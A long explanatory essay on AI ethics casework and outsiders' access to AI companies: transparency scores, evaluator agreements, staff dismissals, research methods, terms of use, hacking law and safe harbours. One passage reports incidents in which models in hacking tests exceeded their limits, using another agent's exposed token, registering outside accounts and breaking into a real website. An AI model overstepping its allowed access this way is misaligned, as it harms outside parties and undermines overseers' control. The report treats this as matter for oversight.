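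Casuistry begins with judgements that people already share, and in a young industry those may be little more than habits. The care-programme software would have looked normal beside its competitors, because reviewers judged them all by how well they predicted cost. Beauchamp warns that casuists have no clear way to stop a series of cases from developing badly after a poor start. He thinks this is why casuistry declined after 1650, when it had become obvious that rival casuists could justify opposite conclusions.

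Precedents need not protect bad habits, because a precedent is a judgement about what a company did, and that judgement can be negative. The study of the care-programme software, for example, condemned a practice that the whole industry followed. The risk is lower if outsiders help to choose the cases and people affected by the systems help to judge them.

That reply is only partly convincing, because comparing one system with another makes it easy to forget the option of building neither. Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to the city's whole welfare project as disproportionate. Proportionality is a general principle, so the council could appeal to it however well the model compared with others. This is a good reason to use principles as well as cases.

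### Precedents without a court

A court can overturn a decision that ignores precedent, but nobody has that power across AI development. Even the Oversight Board has authority only over Meta, which agreed to that authority and funds the Board. Carozza, in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, says Meta has secured the Board's operations through 2028, but Quartz describes the Board's future role as uncertain.

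A precedent can influence later decisions without binding them. Gábriš notes that the opinions of Roman legal scholars had no official force, yet may have influenced the magistrates who drafted laws. *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future* argues that comparing the Board with a domestic court creates the wrong expectations, and that an international human rights tribunal is a better comparison. Such tribunals, like the Board, depend heavily on the cooperation of those they judge.

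In the tests of face-analysis products, the companies named in the first study soon improved their products, while Amazon and Kairos, which could have learned from the same study, still did badly in the follow-up. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that without enforcement, companies respond more to criticism of their own products than to lessons from someone else's. Regulators or large customers could change that by requiring developers to show how they had dealt with known cases.

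### Models with many uses

A hospital can say what its sepsis model is for, but the model behind a chatbot may write software, explain a diagnosis and draft a letter of complaint. A single judgement about the whole chatbot model would therefore be too broad to guide anyone.

Feng and colleagues chose a smaller case, the single request, which is easy to describe and compare. But a popular chatbot receives far too many requests for people to judge more than a few. The Oversight Board has the same difficulty with posts. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found that the Board had corrected errors in dozens of cases, a tiny fraction of those referred to it.

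A decision made during development is often a better case to study, because it can affect every conversation at once. The rule about stand-ins and the question of when testers' doubts should delay a launch both apply whether a user asks about tax or grief. But such cases are harder to collect. Feng and colleagues found their requests on a public forum, while a researcher who wants to know why a company chose a particular reward needs access to the company's records or staff.

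## Why is commercial AI development closed to outsiders?

Most companies don't give outside researchers access to those records and staff, and they have some good reasons. A published report can reveal an expensive discovery to a rival or give instructions to a criminal. These reasons mostly justify leaving details out of a report or being careful about who handles dangerous or private material, but they rarely justify turning away an ethicist who wants to ask a team why it chose one training target over another.

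### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they make public about their main foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many uses, such as the one behind a chatbot. Of its 100 indicators, each worth one point, 34 concern what went into the model (including data, labour and computing power), 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern what happens once people use it. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices and gathered the information themselves for six of them, including Anthropic and xAI.

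Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the scoring sheet for two of OpenAI's 2025 models, illustrates what it takes to earn a point. OpenAI had said that it trained the models on public information, information from partners, and information from users and its own trainers. It got no point for this because the scorers could not tell exactly how it had acquired the data. OpenAI's only point on the 29 indicators about data and computing power was for naming its web crawler, the program that collects pages for training, and explaining how website owners can block it.

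| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use the models and the effects of that use. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model, which matters because a model can do well on a test if its training data included the answers.

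The average fell in 2025 partly because Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators that year and added companies that had never taken part. The 2024 average had also risen largely because companies could put new information in the reports they submitted. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but withheld both a year later, even though its score rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta lost 29 points and Mistral lost 37, while Amazon lost 2 and Anthropic 5 under the same new indicators, so harder questions are unlikely to explain all of the difference.

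The index measures how much companies publish, not how much access they give outsiders. A company can earn the point about its data workers' pay and conditions by disclosing that it does not know them. A company that publishes a moderate amount can also let a few outsiders see much more, as Anthropic began to do with METR in October 2026.

### Reasons to limit what researchers publish

The usual reason for secrecy is competition. A company may run thousands of costly experiments before it finds a training method that works, and a rival who reads about the method can use it without paying for those experiments. If that happened often, companies would have less reason to fund them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives competition as one of two reasons the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, and uses computing and training information as examples.

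Companies also worry about the researchers themselves. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI feared that evaluators working on their premises would take secrets to competitors. The measures discussed included having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone from working at two AI companies at once. The bar is reasonable, and Wilson accepted a similar restriction when he promised not to work for pymetrics' competitors. Having an employee in the room is more harmful to research on a company's culture, because the ethics staff who spoke bluntly to Ahlawat and colleagues would probably have said less with a coworker listening.

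Competition does not force companies to be as secretive as they are. OpenAI and Anthropic are close rivals, yet Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI, including everything OpenAI disclosed except a programme that rewards people for reporting flaws and a policy on how long the company keeps data. IBM's score of 95 is weaker evidence, because the company sells mainly to other businesses and has less to gain from building the most capable model.

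DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30 points, even though they let anyone, including competitors, download their models. Perhaps their data and methods are worth more to a rival than the finished model. They may also fear copyright claims over training data, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

The details a company regards as secret may be the ones a researcher most needs to report. A person with knowledge of past dealings with AI companies told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. In the case of the flattery update to GPT-4o, the overlap was the reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings, which was both a detail of OpenAI's training and the company's best explanation for what went wrong. OpenAI published the detail, which allowed other developers to learn from the case. If the company had withheld it, an independent investigator could still have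 confirmed that the explanation was sound, but readers would have had little to apply to their own systems.

A company can protect its secrets by removing specific details from a report. It does not need the power to approve the whole report, which would let it block a finding for any reason. Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that OpenAI denied wanting that power and that Anthropic keeps it for evaluators who are new to its models.

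Anthropic's other reason is that some information would help people misuse AI. A detailed account of how an evaluator got past a model's safeguards can show others how to do the same, and it can't be taken back once it is public. This is a strong argument for withholding those steps, but it has little to do with most of the decisions that interest ethicists, since knowing why Amsterdam preferred one measure of fairness to another wouldn't help an attacker.

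Even security reports can usually leave out dangerous details. OpenAI (2026) described two incidents in outside tests of its models without naming the website that one model had attacked or the vulnerable software that another had targeted, and readers could still learn what had gone wrong. The main risk is that a company will call material hazardous when it is only embarrassing, so someone outside the company should see it before it is removed.

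Anthropic treats both of its reasons as limits on publication. Its stated solution is to give evaluators deep access and let them publish their evidence and conclusions on the public's behalf. On that view, a company can have a lot of material it must not publish without having a reason to keep all outsiders from seeing it.

### Reasons to limit who gets access

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and can try to remove its safeguards. Every extra person or computer with access to the weights gives a thief another possible route to them, and editing a report afterwards would not undo a theft. Anthropic (2023) told the American government that outside auditors must be able to protect valuable intellectual property whose theft could threaten national security.

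This argument justifies strict control over the weights, but a researcher can interview developers or read the minutes of a launch meeting without access to them. The argument also doesn't apply to a company that has already published its weights.

Outside testing can cause harm even when nothing is stolen. On 4 August 2026, OpenAI described two sets of tests in which its models had exceeded the testers' intended limits. In one set, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, asked models to break into simulated networks, with live internet access and some safeguards switched off. The institute found 19 events in which models went out of bounds. Two involved an OpenAI model, and the rest involved another company's. In one of the two, the OpenAI model used an access token that the other company's agent had left in public view, and registered accounts with outside services. The institute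 had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. It detected the activity three days after the evaluation began and contained it within about an hour.

Irregular, a company that OpenAI uses for security testing, ran the other tests. They were supposed to have no internet connection, but a configuration mistake left one open. A target's invented name happened to match a real web address, so the model treated the real website as part of the exercise and broke into it.

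OpenAI responded by announcing a review of its approach to third-party testing. The review would cover how the company identifies high-risk tests, when it allows internet access or weaker safeguards, how testers isolate and monitor the models, and when they must stop and report an incident. The announcement described plans for stricter rules but did not include the rules.

Tests like these warrant tighter controls, but that is no reason to prefer a company's own testers. The agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a test inside OpenAI. The risk came from giving capable models difficult hacking tasks behind weak barriers, so the same precautions should apply whoever runs the test. Researchers who study how a team sets its priorities don't pose this risk.

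Privacy is the other good reason to limit access. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and they have not agreed to let outside researchers read those conversations. Deleting names may not be enough, because the details of a conversation can still reveal who wrote it. A company that hands over raw conversations can harm its users even if the researcher publishes nothing.

Researchers can answer some questions without seeing users' conversations. In one arrangement, outside partners chose the research questions, and Anthropic ran a system that sorted conversations into groups, dropped any group that was too small, and returned descriptions and counts of the rest. This protected users, but the partners had to trust the totals they were given, much as the journalists in Amsterdam had to trust the city's. Obermeyer and colleagues, by contrast, had the hospital's records, so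 they could compare individual patients' scores with their illnesses. Privacy is therefore a reason to set careful conditions on the use of personal data, but a complete ban would have prevented one of the most useful case studies in the field.

Protecting people's data is another reason to keep development closed, but companies sometimes withhold information that would help those people. OpenAI has said that it trains on information from users, but Stanford CRFM recorded no disclosure of how users of the main products involved learn about this. OpenAI could disclose how users are informed without exposing anyone's conversations.

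### Reasons that justify neither

A company's lawyers may see outside research as creating evidence against their client. Once a researcher documents that a product treats one group worse, a claimant can argue that the company knew. A company that looks for problems could then end up worse off than a competitor that avoids looking, so companies can reasonably complain that the law gives them a bad incentive.

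Openness can supply material for a lawsuit. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a case in which four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that coordinating on pace would need an exemption from competition law, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company would not wait for one. The executives chose to make these statements, so the case is only indirect evidence about the risk of admitting researchers.

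Fear of liability does not justify secrecy. If a product has harmed people, hiding the evidence leaves them to bear the consequences. A company can fairly ask for time to fix a fault before publication, such as the 30 days pymetrics asked for. Lawmakers could also treat companies that search for faults and repair them more leniently than companies that do neither.

The cost of outside research is easier to exaggerate. Researchers need someone to explain the system, find documents and set up secure computers, and the people who know the system best are usually the busiest. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the company and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work. There is no settled system for funding such work.

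But that money is meant to build up a new field, and a single case study such as the pymetrics audit costs far less. AI21 Labs and Writer, two of the three top scorers in the Transparency Index, are tiny compared with Google or Meta. A start-up with a dozen employees may have good reason to refuse a visit that would take up a month of their time. The largest AI companies have a reason to limit the number of research teams because of cost, but they could afford more than a few.

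Companies say less about their fear of bad publicity, but the fear has some basis, because openness can make a careful company look worse than a secretive one. For example, most of the agent incidents METR collected are Anthropic's, but that may only be because Anthropic published more. The Transparency Index scored five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and all five finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

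Companies probably withhold some information because it would embarrass them. Knowing how much a model's training data overlaps with its tests would hardly help a rival build a better one, but it might make the company's published results less impressive. Embarrassing companies is also one of the main ways outside research has improved products, including face-analysis software. A company should only be able to reply to criticism and correct mistakes. OpenAI seems to accept this in principle. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that allow OpenAI to ask one evaluator to remove confidential information, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable.

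### What employees can say

Researchers who test a product without permission may be banned or sued under its terms of use. An employee who talks to them may be fired. Employees usually sign confidentiality agreements promising not to reveal non-public information they learn at work. Companies need some such promise because their staff know trade secrets and can read private data. But an agreement may cover almost everything a case study needs, including who argued against a launch and what the team tried first.

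A non-disparagement agreement goes further, because it forbids even criticism of the company that reveals no secret. In exit papers used until 2024, OpenAI threatened departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they refused to sign one. The company dropped the terms after they became public. Such an agreement mainly protects the company's reputation, since trade secrets, security and users' privacy don't depend on it.

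Whistleblowing policies set out how employees can report wrongdoing and what protection they will get. When Anthropic published its policy, AIWI, a group that works on whistleblowing at AI companies, noted that only OpenAI had done so before. Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published nothing or only fragments. Even a good policy would be of limited help to the research Mittelstadt wanted. Whistleblower protections mostly cover people who report lawbreaking or serious danger, and a developer who tells an ethicist why the team chose a particular fairness measure is usually reporting neither.

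The limits became a public issue on 1 October 2026, when news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. The Wall Street Journal's sources originally alleged that the three had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (reported in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

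In CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, an OpenAI spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". The company also described a pattern of misconduct. A week later, it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI has not said publicly what each person did, and it has not linked the dismissals to METR.

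The three replied on 8 October with a four-page letter. They denied wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and denied leaking concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model to The Information, a news site. Each also gave a separate account. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) presents these accounts alongside the company's. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally, never in writing, that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said that OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and that its IT staff had not removed it when she asked.

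Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this from the public evidence. The accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since Korbak could have had good reasons for what he told METR and still have broken a rule about how to share it. OpenAI may also have legal reasons not to publish details about former employees. But it made a serious accusation without giving the public any way to check it, and at least one of the accused says he never got the reason in writing.

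The letter warned that the dismissals would make other employees afraid to speak and might serve to justify ending or narrowing METR's work at OpenAI. The company did not end that work, and on 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz lists METR among them. It is much harder to find out whether employees now say less to those assessors. Unless the company states in writing what staff may share, employees who saw a colleague lose a job after working closely with evaluators have reason to be cautious, whichever account is true. Anthropic's agreement with METR at least permits its employees to discuss confidential information.

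## What can researchers study without a company's permission?

Outside researchers can learn a lot about a commercial AI system without meeting its developers or reading the company's files. They can send the system questions, open accounts on it, collect public material, or ask its users for their conversations. These methods show what a system does but rarely why the company built it that way, and some break the company's terms of use.

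### Matched inputs

Buolamwini and Gebru tested face-analysis products by sending them photographs of different people. In a matched-input test, researchers go further and send pairs of inputs that differ in only one detail. If the answers differ consistently, that detail probably caused the difference. Researchers can run the test through a product's website or its application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests automatically.

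Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an AI system that screens job applications responds to an applicant's race. The researcher takes 400 CVs and sends each one twice, once with a name common among white Americans and once with a name common among Black Americans. These results are invented:

| | Recommended under the Black name | Rejected under the Black name |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommended under the white name** | 180 | 40 |
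| **Rejected under the white name** | 20 | 160 |

The system recommended 220 of the 400 CVs (55%) under the white names and 200 (50%) under the Black names, so the estimated effect of the name is 5 percentage points. Sixty CVs got different answers under the two names, with 40 recommended only under the white name and 20 only under the Black name. Some of those answers might have changed anyway, because AI models often answer the same question differently on a second try. But random changes should go in each direction about equally often, and they would produce a split at least this uneven only about 1.4% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, a range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 1.2 to 8.8 points, so the researcher can be fairly sure that the name has an effect but not how large it is.

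An unannounced update could produce the same figures without any bias. Suppose the researcher sent all the white-named CVs on Monday and all the Black-named ones on Tuesday, and the company made the model stricter overnight. The model might then recommend 55% of CVs on Monday and 50% on Tuesday, regardless of name. The researcher can prevent this mistake by sending both versions of each CV within seconds of each other, in random order. An update halfway through the test can still make the average misleading. If the gap was 10 points for the first 200 CVs and zero for the remaining 200, the average would be 5 points, which is wrong for both versions of the model.

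Such changes happen often enough to matter. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) checked 189 model connections at 10 providers every hour for more than four months. Each check requested a single token (a word or part of one) and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to the possible choices. The study found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights anyone can download. The company that hosts such a model can change how it runs, even though users might expect it to stay the same. Two hosts, Lambda and Nebius AI, told the researchers that they could not share details.

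DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months, according to *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026). Of the nine model developers examined in the paper, five documented a way to request a fixed version, which a careful tester should use. But none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them was the one described in its safety report. Seven of the nine ran their own chatbots, and none of those seven disclosed exactly which version the chatbot was using. Results from testing through an API may therefore not apply to the product that most people use.

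A well-run matched-input test provides good evidence that a detail such as an applicant's name changes a system's answers. It cannot measure how many real applicants lost out on a job, because employers may ignore the system's recommendation and real applicants differ in more than their names. Finding out how the model produces the difference usually requires deeper access to the model.

### Test accounts

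Some systems respond to a user's profile and history as well as to a single question. Researchers can study these systems with test accounts for invented people, and can use software to operate the accounts. Wilson and Mislove, who later audited pymetrics, planned to study job sites such as LinkedIn and Monster this way. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's opinion in *Sandvig v. Barr*, they would create fictitious job seekers, post fictitious jobs, and test whether race, gender or age affected how a site ranked the candidates. They would label every profile and job advertisement as fictitious so that nobody wasted time on them.

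Test accounts let researchers control everything about the user, but not what the site does. A new account also lacks years of searches and messages, so the test may miss differences that develop slowly. Researchers can look for these differences by recruiting real people. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, draws partly on an experiment in which 110 participants talked weekly for four weeks to a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions. The researchers knew exactly how that chatbot was set up, but it was not a commercial companion product.

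### Public pages

*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) is a study of Character.AI, a site where people talk to chatbots that play characters. The researchers used Reddit posts to find out what users wanted from the chatbots and what went wrong. Posts like these can alert researchers to problems nobody had thought to test for, but they don't reliably show how common those problems are, since many Character.AI users never post on Reddit and those who do may have unusual experiences.

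Character.AI has no API for researchers. The researchers justified their data collection partly by citing a US Justice Department memo on good-faith security research. The memo fits their work poorly, because it is about finding security flaws and they were mostly studying what users liked.

Collecting public pages works better for social media than for chatbots, whose answers are usually visible only to the person who asked. But it can work very well when an AI system acts in public, as OpenAI's agents did on the German wiki.

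### Conversations that users donate

In the European Union, users have a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used this right to get their ChatGPT histories and donated them to researchers. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) extends the method to Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, with 171,264 conversations from 613 people. Users make the request, so the company has no say in what the researchers study.

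Donated histories show how people use a product over months, and researchers can sometimes link them to records of what the donors did next. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) links 425 ChatGPT histories to the donors' records on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. A chat history alone would not show which paid tasks a donor had submitted, but with the Prolific records the researchers could look for signs that donors had used ChatGPT to do them.

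The main weakness is that donors differ from other users. The researchers got the 425 histories by inviting back 767 people from an earlier study, which had accepted only regular ChatGPT users who had completed more than ten Prolific studies. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that Character.AI users who donated their chats were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer, disclosed more about themselves and reported lower well-being than those who did not. These differences are a serious problem for a study of well-being. The study corrected for them statistically, but such corrections depend on assumptions about the people who kept their chats private.

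Donations can also leave out important information. *When Chatbots Accommodate* uses 145 of 553 donated transcripts, excluding very short ones and role-play unconnected with the user's real identity. The transcripts did not include the instructions that users or platforms had given the chatbots, so if a chatbot encouraged something harmful, readers could not always tell whether the company's settings or the user's own character description had caused it.

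### Public collections of conversations

Researchers usually cannot share donated chat histories, because the histories are full of private details. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) instead offered free access to OpenAI's models to anyone who agreed to have their conversations recorded, and published a million of them. Other researchers can therefore check each other's work on the same material. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), for example, uses 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. It excludes immediate refusals and conversations tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. Those exclusions make sense in a study of ordinary use, but readers can learn little from it about deliberate misuse.

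WildChat's users accepted a free chatbot in return for being recorded, and they may use it differently from paying customers. They reached the models through a page on Hugging Face, not through ChatGPT itself. WildChat identifies users only by a scrambled version of their internet address, so it can count one person as several, or several people on a shared connection as one. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge, irregular spikes in activity in the later part of an expanded version, and treats its findings about individual users with caution. The original million conversations end in May 2024 and mostly involve GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they are weak evidence about the models people used in late 2026.

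### Terms of use

Companies can respond to unwelcome research by suspending the researcher's account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. It describes only one case in detail, to protect the other researchers. Midjourney repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist investigating whether its image generator copied existing work. Southen lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions and could not easily open new accounts, because the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

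Southen co-wrote the paper. Longpre and colleagues admit that their evidence comes from people who chose to do this research. They probably underestimate how often worry deters research, since people too worried to start a study have no suspension to report. They also describe researchers who choose milder tests to avoid trouble, or share their findings only with close contacts.

Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine companies had terms that might restrict benchmarking, which means testing models on standard tasks to compare them. Cohere explicitly forbade it, although it scored well for disclosure. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) had broader rules against using their services to compete with them. It is debatable whether these rules limit benchmarking, since a university that tests a chatbot for bias is not building a rival. In 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's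 access under such a rule, and press reports mentioned benchmarking as one of its concerns. But OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an academic.

### Hacking law

American researchers used to fear criminal charges as well. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed authorised access, and prosecutors could argue that this covered breaking a website's terms. Wilson and Mislove knew that their fictitious profiles would violate the job sites' terms, so they went to court before starting. In March 2020, the judge in *Sandvig v. Barr* ruled that merely violating a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the act. The ACLU of D.C., which represented the researchers, welcomed the result but noted that it was only one judge's opinion.

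The Supreme Court took a similar view in 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant, was allowed to use a police database only for police work, but he searched it for licence plate information for personal profit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the court decided by six votes to three that he had not broken the hacking law, because the information was not off limits to him. Kerr (2021), in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren*, explains the test in terms of gates. People break the law by getting past a closed gate, such as a password they have no right to use, but not by going through an open one for a forbidden purpose.

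A researcher who signs up for a chatbot and asks it prohibited questions has probably come through an open gate. It is less clear whether someone who opens a new account after a ban has done so. The court declined, in a footnote, to decide whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts and policies can too. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a company might still be able to withdraw permission by sending someone a letter telling them to stop.

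A federal appeals court again took a narrow view of hacking claims in August 2026. It lifted an order that had stopped Perplexity's AI tool from shopping on Amazon for its users, and found Amazon unlikely to win its hacking claim, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. The ruling came early in a commercial dispute, but it should reassure researchers who use automated tools.

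None of these decisions stops a company from closing a researcher's account or suing for breach of contract. Longpre and colleagues point to another American law, which allows lawsuits against people who get around technical protections on copyrighted works. Most outside testers now have little risk of going to prison, but they still face a real risk of an expensive lawsuit.

### Facebook and X

New York University's Ad Observatory studied political advertising on Facebook using data that volunteers shared through a browser extension. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts. Clark (2021) gave the company's reasons in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People’s Privacy*. He wrote that the project had collected data by unauthorised means, that Facebook had spent months trying to arrange access that protected privacy, and that the company had acted in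 line with its privacy programme under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

The FTC objected within days. Levine (2021), in *Misleading Claims Regarding FTC Consent Decree*, told Mark Zuckerberg that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and noted that Facebook had since admitted the order did not require the shutdown. The journalist Angwin was puzzled that Facebook had acted against the researchers personally but not against the extension. Laura Edelson, who led the project, doubted that privacy was the real motive. If Facebook was genuinely concerned about what the extension collected, as it may have been, leaving the extension alone made little sense.

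X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had used automated tools to collect posts for its research on hate speech. X said this violated its terms and that the resulting reports had cost it millions of dollars in advertising. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024 and found that X had sued to punish the centre for its criticism. On appeal, X argued that the case was about "data security" and not speech, according to MediaPost's *Musk Battles Hate Speech Researchers*.

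The appeal judges heard the case on 30 September 2026 and seemed sceptical of X's claims. One doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information (Law360, *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*). The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group that supports the centre in court, lists the case as awaiting a decision (*X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*). X has lost so far, but the suit has lasted more than three years, and the prospect of such a long lawsuit could alone deter a small research group.

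### Safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who test its systems in good faith and follow set rules. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts through an independent review of research proposals and a proper appeal against suspensions. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days), and avoid harming users or viewing other people's data. Meta's and Anthropic's policies at the time let the company alone judge good faith, which the proposal would not allow.

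Companies worry that people with bad intentions would claim the same protection. Someone caught asking a chatbot for help with a weapon could say it was research. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection should depend on what people did, not on what they call themselves. Anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would lose that protection, and a company's promise would not protect anyone from criminal prosecution.

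This works well for lawsuits, because a court can examine someone's conduct afterwards. It works less well for account suspensions, because a company must decide quickly whether to cut off someone who may be getting dangerous help. Longpre and colleagues suggest a better approach for suspensions, in which universities or other trusted bodies would approve researchers in advance, give them identifiable access and take responsibility for any misuse. But independent critics may not belong to a suitable institution. Companies could reasonably require approval for tests that seek dangerous instructions and still let anyone run a matched-name test on CVs.

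### What companies promise now

OpenAI widened its safe harbour to cover academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal. By July 2024, it was promising to protect research on "model issues" if the research followed its policy. In March 2026, it also launched a public programme that accepts reports of safety and abuse risks even when they are not security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). A reward programme like this mainly attracts reports of particular faults, and seems less suited to a study that finds small differences in how a chatbot treats men and women across thousands of answers.

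According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Anthropic's policy protects people who test its systems "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability and who do no more than they need to prove it exists. Testers must notify Anthropic before telling anyone else. The company says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. These terms suit a security researcher with one bug to report much better than they suit a social scientist.

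HackerOne (2026), which runs reward programmes for finding flaws, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue researchers, to waive some of their terms of use, and to support researchers if someone else brings a claim. The terms cover only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. HackerOne's announcement lists Anthropic among its customers but does not name any company that has adopted the new terms.

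All these protections are voluntary. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to create a protection for benchmarking, open to researchers who publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the company.

A researcher who finds a flaw also has to work out where to report it. OpenAI has separate channels for security flaws and for model behaviour such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards (OpenAI). The same jailbreak may work on several companies' models. In a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre and a larger group called for standard flaw reports, broad disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. If companies let those reports be published after fixing the flaws, other developers could use them as cases too.

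## What happened when companies shared data with academics?

People who donate their chat histories, or let researchers record their chats in return for a free chatbot, are a small and unusual part of the public. Only the company that runs a product has records of everyone who uses it. Facebook began a large project to share such records with academics in 2018, and AI companies have since tried similar arrangements. Most of these projects let academics ask their own questions, but the company usually kept the raw data, so outsiders had trouble noticing problems with it.

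### Links on Facebook

In April 2018, weeks after news broke that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users, Facebook said it would let academics study how people share and read links on its site. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford set up Social Science One to run the project. Their plan gave Facebook little influence over the results. Senior academics would sign confidentiality agreements, learn what data Facebook held and choose the topics. Other researchers would apply for access, foundations would fund their work, and Facebook could not veto their papers.

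In August 2019 the foundations threatened to withdraw because Facebook had not delivered the data, and researchers received the main dataset only in February 2020. It covered web addresses that people had shared publicly at least 100 times since January 2017, and gave the number of views, clicks, shares and reactions for each one, broken down by traits such as age, gender and country. The cutoff could itself distort even basic statistics, because it excluded addresses that were shared less often.

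Privacy concerns caused much of the delay. Even without names, a detailed table can identify someone. If it shows that exactly one man over 65 in a small country clicked on a link about a rare illness, his neighbours may guess who he is. Facebook therefore used differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to each count before release.

A method is differentially private if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any possible result by a factor of at most e^ε. The data's owner chooses ε, and a smaller value means more privacy and more noise. With ε = 0.1, including someone can make a given result at most about 10.5% more likely. The standard way to publish a count of people with that guarantee is to add a random number, positive or negative, with an average size of 10. That hardly matters for a link that 10,000 people clicked, but it makes the figure for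 a link that 12 people clicked nearly useless. Researchers can still study rarely clicked links in bulk, because most of the noise cancels out when they add up many counts. The total for 1,000 links with 12 clicks each is 12,000, and the published figure would typically be wrong by about 3%. These figures are illustrative, and Facebook used a more complicated version.

Missing data turned out to be a bigger problem than the noise. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto, an associate professor at the University of Urbino, noticed that the research data did not match Facebook's published report on its most widely viewed content, according to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021). Facebook had accidentally left out Americans with no detectable political leaning, who made up about half of its US users. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation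 researchers* (2021) reported that academics had already used the data in many studies of false and misleading information. King said that dozens of papers relied on it and that nobody could tell how badly the error affected them until Facebook supplied corrected data (Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*).
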